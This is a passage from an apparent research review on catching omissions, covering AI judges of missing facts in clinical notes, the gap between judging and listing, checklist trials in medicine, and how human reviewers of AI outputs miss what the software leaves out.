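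Users therefore have to set the threshold on their own notes. After Fox and colleagues did this for the evolved prompt, it caught 32.2% of notes with confirmed omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best ordinary judge. The improvement is worthwhile but much smaller than the benchmark suggested. Fox and colleagues did not adjust the pipeline in the same way, so nobody has shown that it can work on real notes with few false alarms.

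Still, when the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it usually named the same missing fact as the panel (34 of 45 notes). This count is approximate because a program produced it by matching wording.

### Whether a model can write the list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judge whether an item belongs in a set with how well they list the whole set. In formal terms, let V be all the candidates and S the subset that belongs. In the judging task, the model sees one candidate from V at a time and answers whether it is in S. In the listing task, it has to write a list L that matches S exactly. Recall is the share of S that appears in L, and precision is the share of L that belongs in S. F1, the score that AbsenceBench also used, combines them:

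F1 = 2 × (number of items in both L and S) ÷ (number in L + number in S)

Suppose five words in a set of 15 contain a double letter, and a model lists four words, three of them correctly. Its recall is 3/5, its precision is 3/4, and its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Chen and colleagues also scored the judging task with F1, using the candidates the model accepted. They define the gap as the F1 for judging minus the F1 for listing.

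Their simplest test used 240 sets of 15 words, with rules such as "contains a double letter". The model could see all 15 words in both tasks, so it did not have to think of any candidates.

| Model | Judging | Listing | Listing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

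Every model was better at judging than at listing when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning almost removed the gap for the two strongest models, probably because it let them check the words one at a time. Three small Qwen models also did well when Chen and colleagues asked them to write a short program to pick out the right words. The programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00, but the prompt had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code.

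Models did worse when they had to work out the requirements themselves. Chen and colleagues asked them to write tests from a description of what a program should do. Here S is the set of all correct programs, and L is the set of all programs that pass the tests. The Qwen models' tests rejected at least 94% of incorrect programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. The same models were much better at judging whether a given program was correct, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90.

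Reasoning helped less consistently with writing tests. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for judging programs. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.48, although that could be chance. Newer models may do better.

The tests failed mostly because they specified wrong answers, not because they left something out. In one set of 164 test suites, 70% ran properly but rejected a program known to be correct, usually because the model had chosen sensible inputs and then miscalculated the expected answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with the output of a correct program, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of incorrect programs. This repair requires a correct program, which people writing tests for new software don't have.

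Listing the facts in a transcript is more like the word task, because all the facts are on the page. This may be why Fox and colleagues' extraction method recovered nearly all the facts that people had listed for scripted consultations. On transcripts of recorded consultations between doctors and actors, the first version produced seriously faulty lists in 19 of 57 cases. For example, it treated garbled speech as definite fact and padded the lists with small talk. The researchers rewrote the prompt, corrected the input and deleted some disputed items, which reduced the failures to four.

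Deciding what a treatment plan should contain is closer to writing tests. The case description doesn't list the necessary actions, so the model has to work them out.

### Reviewing a list for gaps

Asking a model to review the list brings back the original difficulty of detecting omissions. Chen and colleagues gave models a definition and a list of words with that meaning from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They had added two wrong words to some lists and removed two correct words from others. The models could remove or add words.

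| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model seems to have narrowed the gap mostly by guessing. It added an average of 5.5 words to lists that were already complete, compared with about one for the smaller models. Some of those additions may have been correct, since WordNet doesn't include every synonym.

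The word-and-rule task avoids that problem, and GPT-5.1 did much better on it. It caught 94.3% of the planted wrong words and restored 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also removed words from 64.0% of the correct lists and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. The subtraction is harsh for missing words, because any added word counted as a false alarm but only the right word counted as a detection.

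Even a reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any item they think of belongs on a list may also be unable to tell whether the list is complete. Suppose it contains A, B and C. If the reviewer never thinks of D, they can't tell whether D should be there too. Knowing that the complete list has four items would show that one is missing, but not which one. This logical limit disappears when the reviewer can check every candidate, as with the 15 words. A short transcript comes close to allowing this.

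Combining several attempts still leaves gaps. Chen and colleagues had models write ten lists for the same question and merged them, but the merged lists contained at most 55% of the correct items. When the same models then filtered the merged lists, the results were not consistently better than a single attempt.

A similar pattern may occur in practice. Chen and colleagues examined answer keys that models had written for school test questions. An automated grader attributed 316 errors to correct answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. Repeated self-review reduced wrong answers, but missing ones increased. However, the grader was unreliable. When it regraded fill-in questions it had failed, it failed only 25% of them again, so the ratio of almost ten missing answers to one wrong answer is weak evidence.

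### Lists written by experts

Researchers were checking summaries against lists of expected content long before they used language models as judges. Reiter's early example is the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators identify the pieces of content in their summaries. Pieces that appear in more summaries count for more. The method therefore bases importance on agreement between writers instead of a severity rubric, but it requires several human-written summaries of every source. Later researchers automated parts of it.

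MED-OMIT, which Schumacher and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied the idea to medical summaries by listing facts and weighting the missing ones by importance. Fox and colleagues describe it as the direct ancestor of their pipeline. They added a test of whether such a list helps a judge detect omissions when other changes fail, and they replaced the average with a rule about critical facts.

Experts are most useful when the source doesn't state what the output needs. For example, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation in HealthBench, and physicians rated possible actions in Wu and colleagues' study. DeLucia and colleagues' model judges were much better at recognising incomplete answers when they had the HealthBench criteria as a checklist. Because the labels came from the same criteria, this shows that models can apply an expert's list consistently, but not that the list is complete.

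Models don't yet seem to be a good substitute for experts in writing such criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which models wrote much worse rubrics than people did. The models had more trouble writing rubrics than applying them, which fits the gap between listing and judging.

People also leave things out when they write these lists. Fox and colleagues compared lists that people wrote for 30 scripted consultations with lists that a model made from the transcripts alone. In seven of the consultations, the model's list included important facts missing from the human list, 13 in total. Most were advice on when to seek further help or symptoms the patient said they did not have. The model's lists were also much longer, averaging 42.4 facts compared with 24.1, and a longer list can lead to more false alarms. A person could start from the model's list, delete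 what doesn't matter and add requirements that the transcript doesn't mention, but neither Fox and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

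## What trials of checklists show

Model judges find more omissions when they give a separate verdict on each fact than when they rate a whole note. A checklist is the obvious equivalent for people. Trials of checklists have had mixed results, partly because the word covers three kinds of tool. Some checklists name places to look or items to report, such as the parts of a chest X-ray or the possible causes of breathlessness. Others name steps to perform, such as confirming a patient's identity before surgery. The rest are general reminders to think again. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review of diagnostic error, describes a reminder called TWED, which prompts doctors to consider threats, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and "dispositional factors" that may influence their judgement.

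### Lists of places to look on an image

The satisfaction of search effect shrank in the experiment where observers described their search of a chest X-ray aloud. The researchers suspected that these observers had in effect made their own checklists. To test this, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, gave 20 observers a formal checklist to use with the same set of images. Adding a nodule no longer made the observers less accurate at detecting other abnormalities, but their average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the observers who had talked through their search. The two experiments used different observers, so the checklist may not account for the whole gap. Berbaum and colleagues suggested that the checklist interfered with the observers' own way of searching, and advised against using one to reduce satisfaction of search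 errors.

The observers also had to turn away from the image to use the checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) removed this problem by using a spoken checklist in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. Twenty radiologists used it to read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). A list of places to look may be the wrong remedy for this reluctance.

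Radiology textbooks recommend inspecting an image in a fixed order, on the theory that readers will then look at all of it and miss less. *Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015) tested both parts of this theory with eye-tracking. In the first experiment, radiologists viewed five normal chest images in a more consistent order than students did but looked at less of each image (49.6% compared with 62.9%). The radiologists were still faster and at least as accurate.

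In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 75 medical students to watch one of three half-hour training videos, then gave them 22 images containing 54 abnormalities in total.

| Training | Share of image viewed | Abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|
| Check anatomical structures in a fixed order | 64.6% | 45% |
| Divide the image into nine segments and inspect each | 66.7% | 39% |
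| Look at whatever attracts attention | 59.7% | 47% |

The students who inspected every segment looked at more of the image than those who followed their attention, but found significantly fewer abnormalities. The fixed order made no significant difference. A single session may be too short to learn a new way of searching. Still, the result fits the earlier eye-tracking evidence that radiologists usually look at the abnormalities they miss.

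A more specific list did help students. *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* (Kok, Abed and Robben, 2017) tested a list that named common pitfalls and frequently missed diagnoses for each part of the chest. Forty students read 18 images, and half of the students had the list. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the list found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9% (p = 0.04), a gain of about one abnormality for every four images. The groups did not differ significantly on the three images with one abnormality or the two normal ones, but these were too few to be informative. Both groups wrongly reported an abnormality on nearly two-thirds of the normal images.

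The list may have worked because it named things to find as well as places to look. Or students may benefit because they have no routine of their own to disrupt. The two explanations have different implications for experienced reviewers, and these trials don't distinguish between them.

### A separate answer for every item

Radiologists looking for one disease are also expected to report anything else important they see. Researchers simulated this task in the laboratory with volunteers who had no medical training. The volunteers memorised three pictures of particular objects, which stood for the suspected disease, and three categories such as "animals", which stood for incidental findings. They then searched displays of up to 12 objects. The researchers tried three ways to help the volunteers miss fewer objects from the categories.

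| Remedy | Category targets missed |
|---|---|
| A marked object to identify after every ten displays, as a reminder | 30% |
| One question about the pictures, then another about the categories | 35% |
| A yes-or-no answer for each of the six targets | 18% |

The reminders made no difference, and forgetting did not explain the misses. When a red box marked an object, volunteers almost always knew whether it belonged to one of their categories. Another group had only one category to remember and still missed 26% of the objects in it.

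Asking two questions failed because the volunteers did most of their searching before they answered the first. They spent about two seconds on the first question and one second on the second. This may be why the result differs from the experiment with simulated mammograms, in which people made fewer errors when they looked for masses and calcifications separately.

Requiring an answer for every target was the only remedy that worked, but it took about 8.5 seconds per display. The improvement is somewhat uncertain because only 11 volunteers used the checklist, and at least 70% of their displays contained a target, compared with 50% in the other experiments. People tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common. A real scan also has far more than six possible incidental findings, and few radiologists would agree to answer a question about each.

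### Report templates

Hospitals often build a checklist into the report, with a heading or a field for each item. *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (Johnson, Chen and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 34 radiology residents. All of them dictated reports on the same 25 brain scans in their own words. Four months later, 16 residents repeated the task, while the other 18 reported the scans with structured software. A neuroradiologist scored the reports.

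| Group | Completeness, first round | Completeness, second round | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation both times | 67.8 | 71.7 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Dictation, then structured software | 68.7 | 54.3 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

*Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009), from Wake Forest University School of Medicine, describes how residents' reports became much less complete with software that was supposed to make them more complete. Residents had to choose standard words and phrases from pull-down menus, so this was not a test of a simple list. They complained that the software was slow and restricted what they could report. A resident who sees something that no menu offers may leave it out.

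A plainer template did no better. In *Checklists May Be Safe, But They Don't Teach* (2012), Powell, Silberzweig and colleagues introduced a checklist for CT scans of the face at two residency programmes. At the programme that required it, residents used it for 84.7% of reports, and the share of scans with a missed finding rose from 15.7% to 27.2%. At the other, residents used it for only 2.7% of reports, and the share rose from 16.5% to 20.6%, which was not a statistically significant change.

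The template probably doesn't explain the whole increase. At the programme that required it, reports written without it had a miss rate of 21%, also higher than in the year before. The rate for reports that used it works out at about 28%. The study compared a full year with the following six months, so the residents may have differed in experience. Half of them said the template hindered their search.

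Other results are better. Residents at the Mayo Clinic who used a template for CT scans of the blood vessels in the head and neck had half as many reports revised, according to Radiology Business. *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* is the most relevant to omissions. It compared 111 reports written before a new template was introduced with 125 written afterward. The scans were of patients with suspected cognitive impairment, and the template included established scales for rating four features. The share of reports that mentioned shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, rose from 29% to 76%. The detection rate for this shrinkage rose from 10% to 55%, so radiologists were not just writing "no shrinkage" in more reports. Some of the rise may come from a lower threshold for reporting shrinkage.

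*Errors in oncology CT* (Gormly, Brown and Agarwal, 2024) audited 134 reports on CT scans of cancer patients, drawn from a database of known discrepancies, and found no significant link between templates and errors. The audit had no comparable set of correct reports, which made a link hard to find, so it can't show whether templates prevent errors. It does show that errors occur even when templates are used, since 92 of the reports used one. Nearly all the errors were failures to detect something, and 68% of the missed lesions were in places where the cancer typically spreads.

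### Lists of diagnoses and reminders to think again

A doctor who has not thought of the correct diagnosis could be told to think of alternatives or shown a list of them. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a randomised experiment. Ninety medical students diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests for each. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct one for three of their six patients. The researchers warned this group that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

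| Instructions | Correct final diagnosis | Time per case | Confidence out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a final diagnosis | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| The same, with a list that contained the correct diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| The same, with a list that did not contain it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

Telling students to consider alternative diagnoses had no significant effect. Giving them a list of possible diagnoses greatly improved their accuracy when the list contained the correct one. When it didn't, they were no more accurate than students without help, but they took longer and were more confident.

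Students given the list still considered diagnoses that were not on it. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, they wrote it down in 66% of cases, close to the 69% for students who had only the instruction. They may have been less willing to choose it as their final diagnosis, although the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

These averages give a rough idea of how often a list must contain the correct diagnosis to be useful. If it does so in a share *p* of cases, expected accuracy is 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*). This equals the 49% accuracy of students without help when *p* is about 0.19, and the 53% accuracy of students given the general instruction when *p* is about 0.31. A sensible list of common causes should easily exceed both thresholds, but the cases that most need help may be the unusual ones it leaves out.

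Research on general reminders is mostly discouraging. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a 2026 review, concludes that many methods for countering bias have little or no effect on accuracy. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 systematic review, found only four studies of diagnostic checklists. Checklists improved accuracy in two of them, both in cardiology, but a symptom checklist did no better than usual care.

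Specific checklist items don't guarantee better detection either. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, randomly assigned 31 paediatricians to read ten heart tracings (ECGs) with or without a ten-item checklist that gave numerical limits for several measurements. Those with the checklist detected 72.5% of the abnormalities linked to sudden death, and those without it detected 79.2% (p = 0.33). False-alarm rates were also similar, at about 17% and 20%. The study was too small to detect a difference of less than about 15 percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible.

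Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that the paediatricians may have lacked the expertise to use the checklist. One item, for example, is whether the angle between two electrical axes of the heart exceeds 90 degrees, and a reminder to check this is of little help to someone who can't measure the angle reliably.

### Steps in surgery and in emergencies

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied after it, and complications fell from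 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff also omitted fewer steps. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites this study as evidence that checklists improve outcomes. A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), did not reproduce the result. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

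Both studies compared periods before and after a change, so neither can rule out other causes. The hospitals in the earlier study had local teams to introduce the checklist, and some had more room for improvement than Ontario's hospitals, where the death rate was already low. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported very high use, but a completed form doesn't prove that anyone carried out the checks. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

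*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013), a randomised experiment, measured omitted steps more directly. Seventeen operating-room teams managed 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The researchers counted the steps that the checklists named, so the result doesn't show how many patients would survive. It is still the strongest evidence here that a checklist can prevent omissions when people know how to perform the steps but may forget some under pressure.

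### When lists help and how they fail

The successful checklists mostly named something specific that users could recognise or do once reminded. The emergency checklists listed the steps for teams to take, and the useful diagnostic checklist named the disease. A prompt such as "consider alternatives" leaves the user to think of the missing item, which is the difficult part.

Timing also matters. Teams in the simulated emergencies had the list in front of them while they decided what to do. In image reading, a list may work better after a first impression than during the search. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites earlier experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors on ECGs and heart examinations when they used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made. Using the list afterwards avoids imposing an order on the initial search, and that imposed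 order may have been the problem in the chest X-ray experiments.

A checklist user needs to answer each item from the evidence. Kok and colleagues describe an experiment by Sibbald and colleagues in which checking a heart diagnosis against a checklist improved accuracy only if the clinicians could re-examine the diagnostic information. Otherwise, clinicians have to answer from their memory of the first examination, which may leave out whatever they missed then.

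Even a conscientious user can answer an item wrongly. In the study of brain tumour scans in *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, an expert completed a structured form that asked about tumours, blood vessels and signs of restricted water movement, which can indicate a stroke, but still missed a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve, an aneurysm and a small stroke. The structured reports were more thorough than ordinary ones overall. But a supervisor who checks only for blank fields would not find these omissions, because a field with a wrong answer is still filled in.

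Lists can also draw attention away from whatever they leave out. Seven of the 20 students who used the chest X-ray checklist considered it incomplete, and some worried that it could mislead them. Kok and colleagues give the example of an item for rib fractures, which might lead a student to forget other rib diseases or fractures elsewhere. This resembles the fault tree experiments, in which people barely noticed that whole branches were missing. The direct evidence from checklists is weaker, since Kämmer's students did slightly worse with an incomplete list, but not significantly.

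A longer list covers more but is less likely to be finished. In the cognitive impairment study, only 29% of reports covered all the features to be rated, up from 6%, even though there were just four. Powell's template shows that residents may make little use of a list their programme doesn't require, and that enforcing a list isn't enough to make it useful.

### Tests with people who review AI outputs

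The clearest benefit of a checklist for reviewing automated work comes from radiotherapy. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) had eight physicists review ten automatically generated treatment plans without a checklist and, two weeks later, ten different plans with one. Half of the plans contained a planted error, such as treatment of the wrong side of the body. The physicists caught 68% of the errors without the checklist and 88% with it (p = 0.02). The detection rate rose from 25% to 75% for doses that were too high or too low, and from 50% to 100% for plans that did not properly cover the area to be treated.

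The checklist had 90 items, and most of the physicists said it was too long. The researchers cut it to 18 by removing checks that physicists already did in their normal review, while keeping those for faults typical of the automated system. They then randomly assigned medical physics residents to review plans with or without the shorter version. The eight residents without it caught 53% of the errors, and the six with it caught 70% (p = 0.08). The paper's average scores per resident imply a smaller gap, of 58% against 70%.

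These results are promising but probably overstate the benefit of checklists. All the physicists used the checklist in their second round, when they had more practice. Some residents assigned to the checklist dropped out. Most importantly, the researchers used the same analysis of likely failures to write the checklist and to choose the errors, which is close to testing a list of diagnoses that always contains the right one. An organisation that knows how its AI system tends to fail could get a similar benefit for those failures, but not necessarily for new ones.

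A checklist did not improve the accuracy of radiographers who had AI help. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiographers read five sets of bone and joint X-rays with an AI system's heatmap, then read them again with the checklist. Correct diagnoses fell from 51 of 70 to 47 of 70, which was not a statistically significant difference. Three radiographers did worse and none did better. The researchers used only cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly, so the experiment can't show whether a checklist helps people reject an AI's wrong diagnosis. It does suggest that asking people to reconsider can lead them to abandon correct answers.

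*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for AI agents. The researchers first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled through the relevant section. The resulting list could look reasonable to someone who didn't open the site.

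The researchers then tried three ways of summarising an agent's work for 12 people who had to judge whether its answer was correct. Participants found the most errors when the summary was organised around the task's specification. For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 participants. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a moderate gain in accuracy is still possible. The increase in confidence is worrying because it also appeared among students whose list lacked the correct diagnosis.

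*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also found that people became more confident in wrong answers. In one experiment, participants researched a model's answers online, half of them with structured guidance from the model on what to investigate. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups came to trust the answers more, including the incorrect ones. In another experiment, with 192 participants, some people read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. As with the list of diagnoses, seeing a specific alternative seems to have helped when the first answer was wrong.

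More checking doesn't necessarily produce the right evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who were overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not examine the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. They could easily have ticked a checklist item such as "Have you tested the output?" without having examined the evidence that mattered.

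A checklist item should therefore name both the requirement and the evidence the reviewer needs to check it. For an AI-written medical note, "Is the note complete?" is a general reminder. "Are the allergies recorded?" is more specific, but a reviewer could answer yes after seeing one allergy when the patient had mentioned two. "Find each allergy in the transcript and mark where it appears in the note" makes the reviewer go back to the source. For the recipe task, a similar item would tell the reviewer to open the appetiser section and compare its entries with the agent's list. This design follows from the experiments with clinicians, but none of these tests of AI review measured whether the design helps reviewers find omissions.

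## Reading order and second reviewers

To find facts missing from an AI-written note, a reviewer has to take each important fact from the transcript and look for it in the note. Checking each statement in the note against the transcript can't reveal omissions.

### The auditor's two tests

Financial auditors call the two directions vouching and tracing. In vouching, they pick entries from the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, and look for the invoice supporting each one. This tests whether the entries are real. In tracing, they pick invoices and look for the matching ledger entries, which tests whether any entries are missing.

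Suppose a company received 200 invoices but recorded only 190 of them in its ledger, which also contains five made-up entries. An auditor who vouches all 195 entries, checking each against the invoices, will find the five made-up ones but none of the ten omissions, because the missing purchases aren't in the ledger. To find those, the auditor has to trace the invoices to the ledger, but even tracing all 200 won't reveal the made-up entries.

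Tracing depends on having all the invoices. If one is lost, the auditor has to start from an earlier record, such as the warehouse's delivery log. Similarly, a transcript can't show that the doctor should have asked about allergies and didn't.

A thorough review needs both vouching, which checks the statements in a summary against the source, and tracing, which checks whether facts in the source appear in the summary. The links that NYU Langone added to its AI summaries support only vouching, and Fox and colleagues' fact list supports only tracing.

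Tracing usually takes longer because the source is longer than the output. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used five collections of medical and scientific texts whose sources were 1.6 to 12.9 times as long as the summaries. In one collection, the hospital notes behind each discharge summary averaged 359 sentences.

### Cancers that the software missed

Reviewers can study the source first or start from the AI's output. The closest evidence on this choice comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. When CAD fails to mark a cancer, the radiologist is in a similar position to someone reading an AI draft that leaves out a finding.

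Three experiments measured how often people found cancers that the software had missed, with and without the software. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, describe the oldest, in which Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers. Bernstein's team had radiologists decide whether 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists later read the same images three more times with verdicts that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had chosen these verdicts themselves and labelled four cancers "normal". Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms.

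| Experiment | Cancers found without software | Cancers found with software that missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 97.3% | 67.0% to 79.3% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 71% | 39% |

All three experiments found a large drop, but the exact sizes are uncertain. Bernstein's figures come from five radiologists each judging four cancers, or 20 decisions in each condition. The unaided reading also came first in Bernstein's and Taib's experiments, so other changes between sessions could have affected the results.

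In Taib's experiment, readers may have become more cautious about reporting cancer. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, their false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%. The later experiments on satisfaction of search found the same pattern. The researchers instead attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses", in a statement quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). Eye-tracking supports this only weakly. Readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a 6% difference that seems too small to explain why detection fell by almost half.

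The radiologists in Bernstein's study followed the supposed AI's verdict in both directions, so greater caution can't explain the results. They missed more of the cancers that the AI called normal, and they raised more false alarms on healthy images it called abnormal, up from 51.4% to at least 80.5%. They missed the most cancers (33.0%) when they believed that the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file. When the AI also drew a box around each supposedly abnormal area, they missed 20.7%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for those marked normal, but this condition always came last, so practice may have helped too.

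These experiments deliberately included many of the software's mistakes. With a more typical mix of cases, AI can improve accuracy overall, as it did for the 150 mammography examinations in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025), those radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has flagged the right area, but it makes the radiologist less likely to find anything the AI missed.

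The software also leads to more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found between screening rounds, mixed with mammograms of healthy women. With CAD, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it, but they recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, compared with 16.9%. These changes are about what one would expect if the radiologists had the same skill but a lower threshold for recalling a patient. The software marked at least one area in 82% of the healthy cases.

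### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Reading the image first should protect radiologists from the software's omissions. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009) describes a US rule based on this idea. The Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they saw the CAD marks. It also told them not to disregard a finding just because the software hadn't marked it.

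The second part of the rule may matter more than the first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's suspicion ratings one category up or down. Radiologists followed a wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's rating first, and changed a correct rating to match a wrong one in 33.9% of cases when they gave their own first.

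Reading first therefore offered little protection when the radiologists could still change their minds. But the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. A radiologist who saw the AI's rating first and agreed with it might have made the same mistake alone, so 36.1% may overstate the AI's influence. The errors were also wrong ratings rather than missed lesions, and someone who has already circled a lesion may be less willing to drop it than to move a rating by one category.

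One solution is to let the AI add findings but not remove any. The final report will then contain everything the radiologist would have found alone, provided that expecting a second check doesn't make the first reading less careful. But the report will also keep all of the radiologist's false alarms and may gain some from the AI.

The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes an AI system that checks reports after radiologists finish them. The AI compares each report with the X-ray and looks for findings that the report leaves out. Among 25,104 X-rays, reviewers confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1%, or about 25 cases. These were mostly lung nodules, collapsed lungs and consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung. The AI can miss findings too, so the true number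 may be higher.

A reviewer of an AI-written note could list the most important facts in the transcript before opening the note, but this would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Starting from an AI-drafted report

Most tests of AI-drafted radiology reports give the radiologist the AI draft first, since editing a draft is quicker than writing a report. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists either edited an AI draft of a chest X-ray report or wrote their own. Editing took about 142 seconds per report, compared with 181 seconds for writing. At least three of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted version in 52.7% of comparisons. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a non-randomised study in which drafts saved more than 63 hours of documentation time.

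A report that starts from an AI draft can be faster to write and generally better, yet still lack a finding that the draft left out. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a simulated AI draft and sometimes from a standard template. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors, including invented and missing findings. The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the draft. The finished reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the draft, a difference that was not statistically significant.

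This result is reassuring about errors in general, but Acosta and colleagues did not report how often readers restored the missing findings. Only about 15 of the finished reports started from a draft with planted errors, so any rate would have been unreliable. The best available figures for findings the AI left out therefore come from the CAD experiments, in which people found between 21% and 79% of the cancers the software had missed. Radiologists who edit a full draft might do better or worse.

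The format of the drafts may have made omissions easier to find. Acosta and colleagues built them from a template that describes every part of the chest as normal, with statements such as "no pericardial effusion". If a draft left out fluid around the heart, this statement would presumably still be there, and a radiologist who checked it against the scan would see that it was false. A draft that listed only abnormal findings would not have contained this statement.

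The display may have reduced this advantage. It highlighted any text that described an abnormality, correct or not, but didn't highlight statements that something was normal. A reader who concentrated on the highlighted text would have verified the reported findings without checking for missing ones.

The standard template lists no abnormalities, so radiologists know they have to search the whole scan. An AI draft that contains most of the findings gives them less reason to do so.

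### A second reader who works independently

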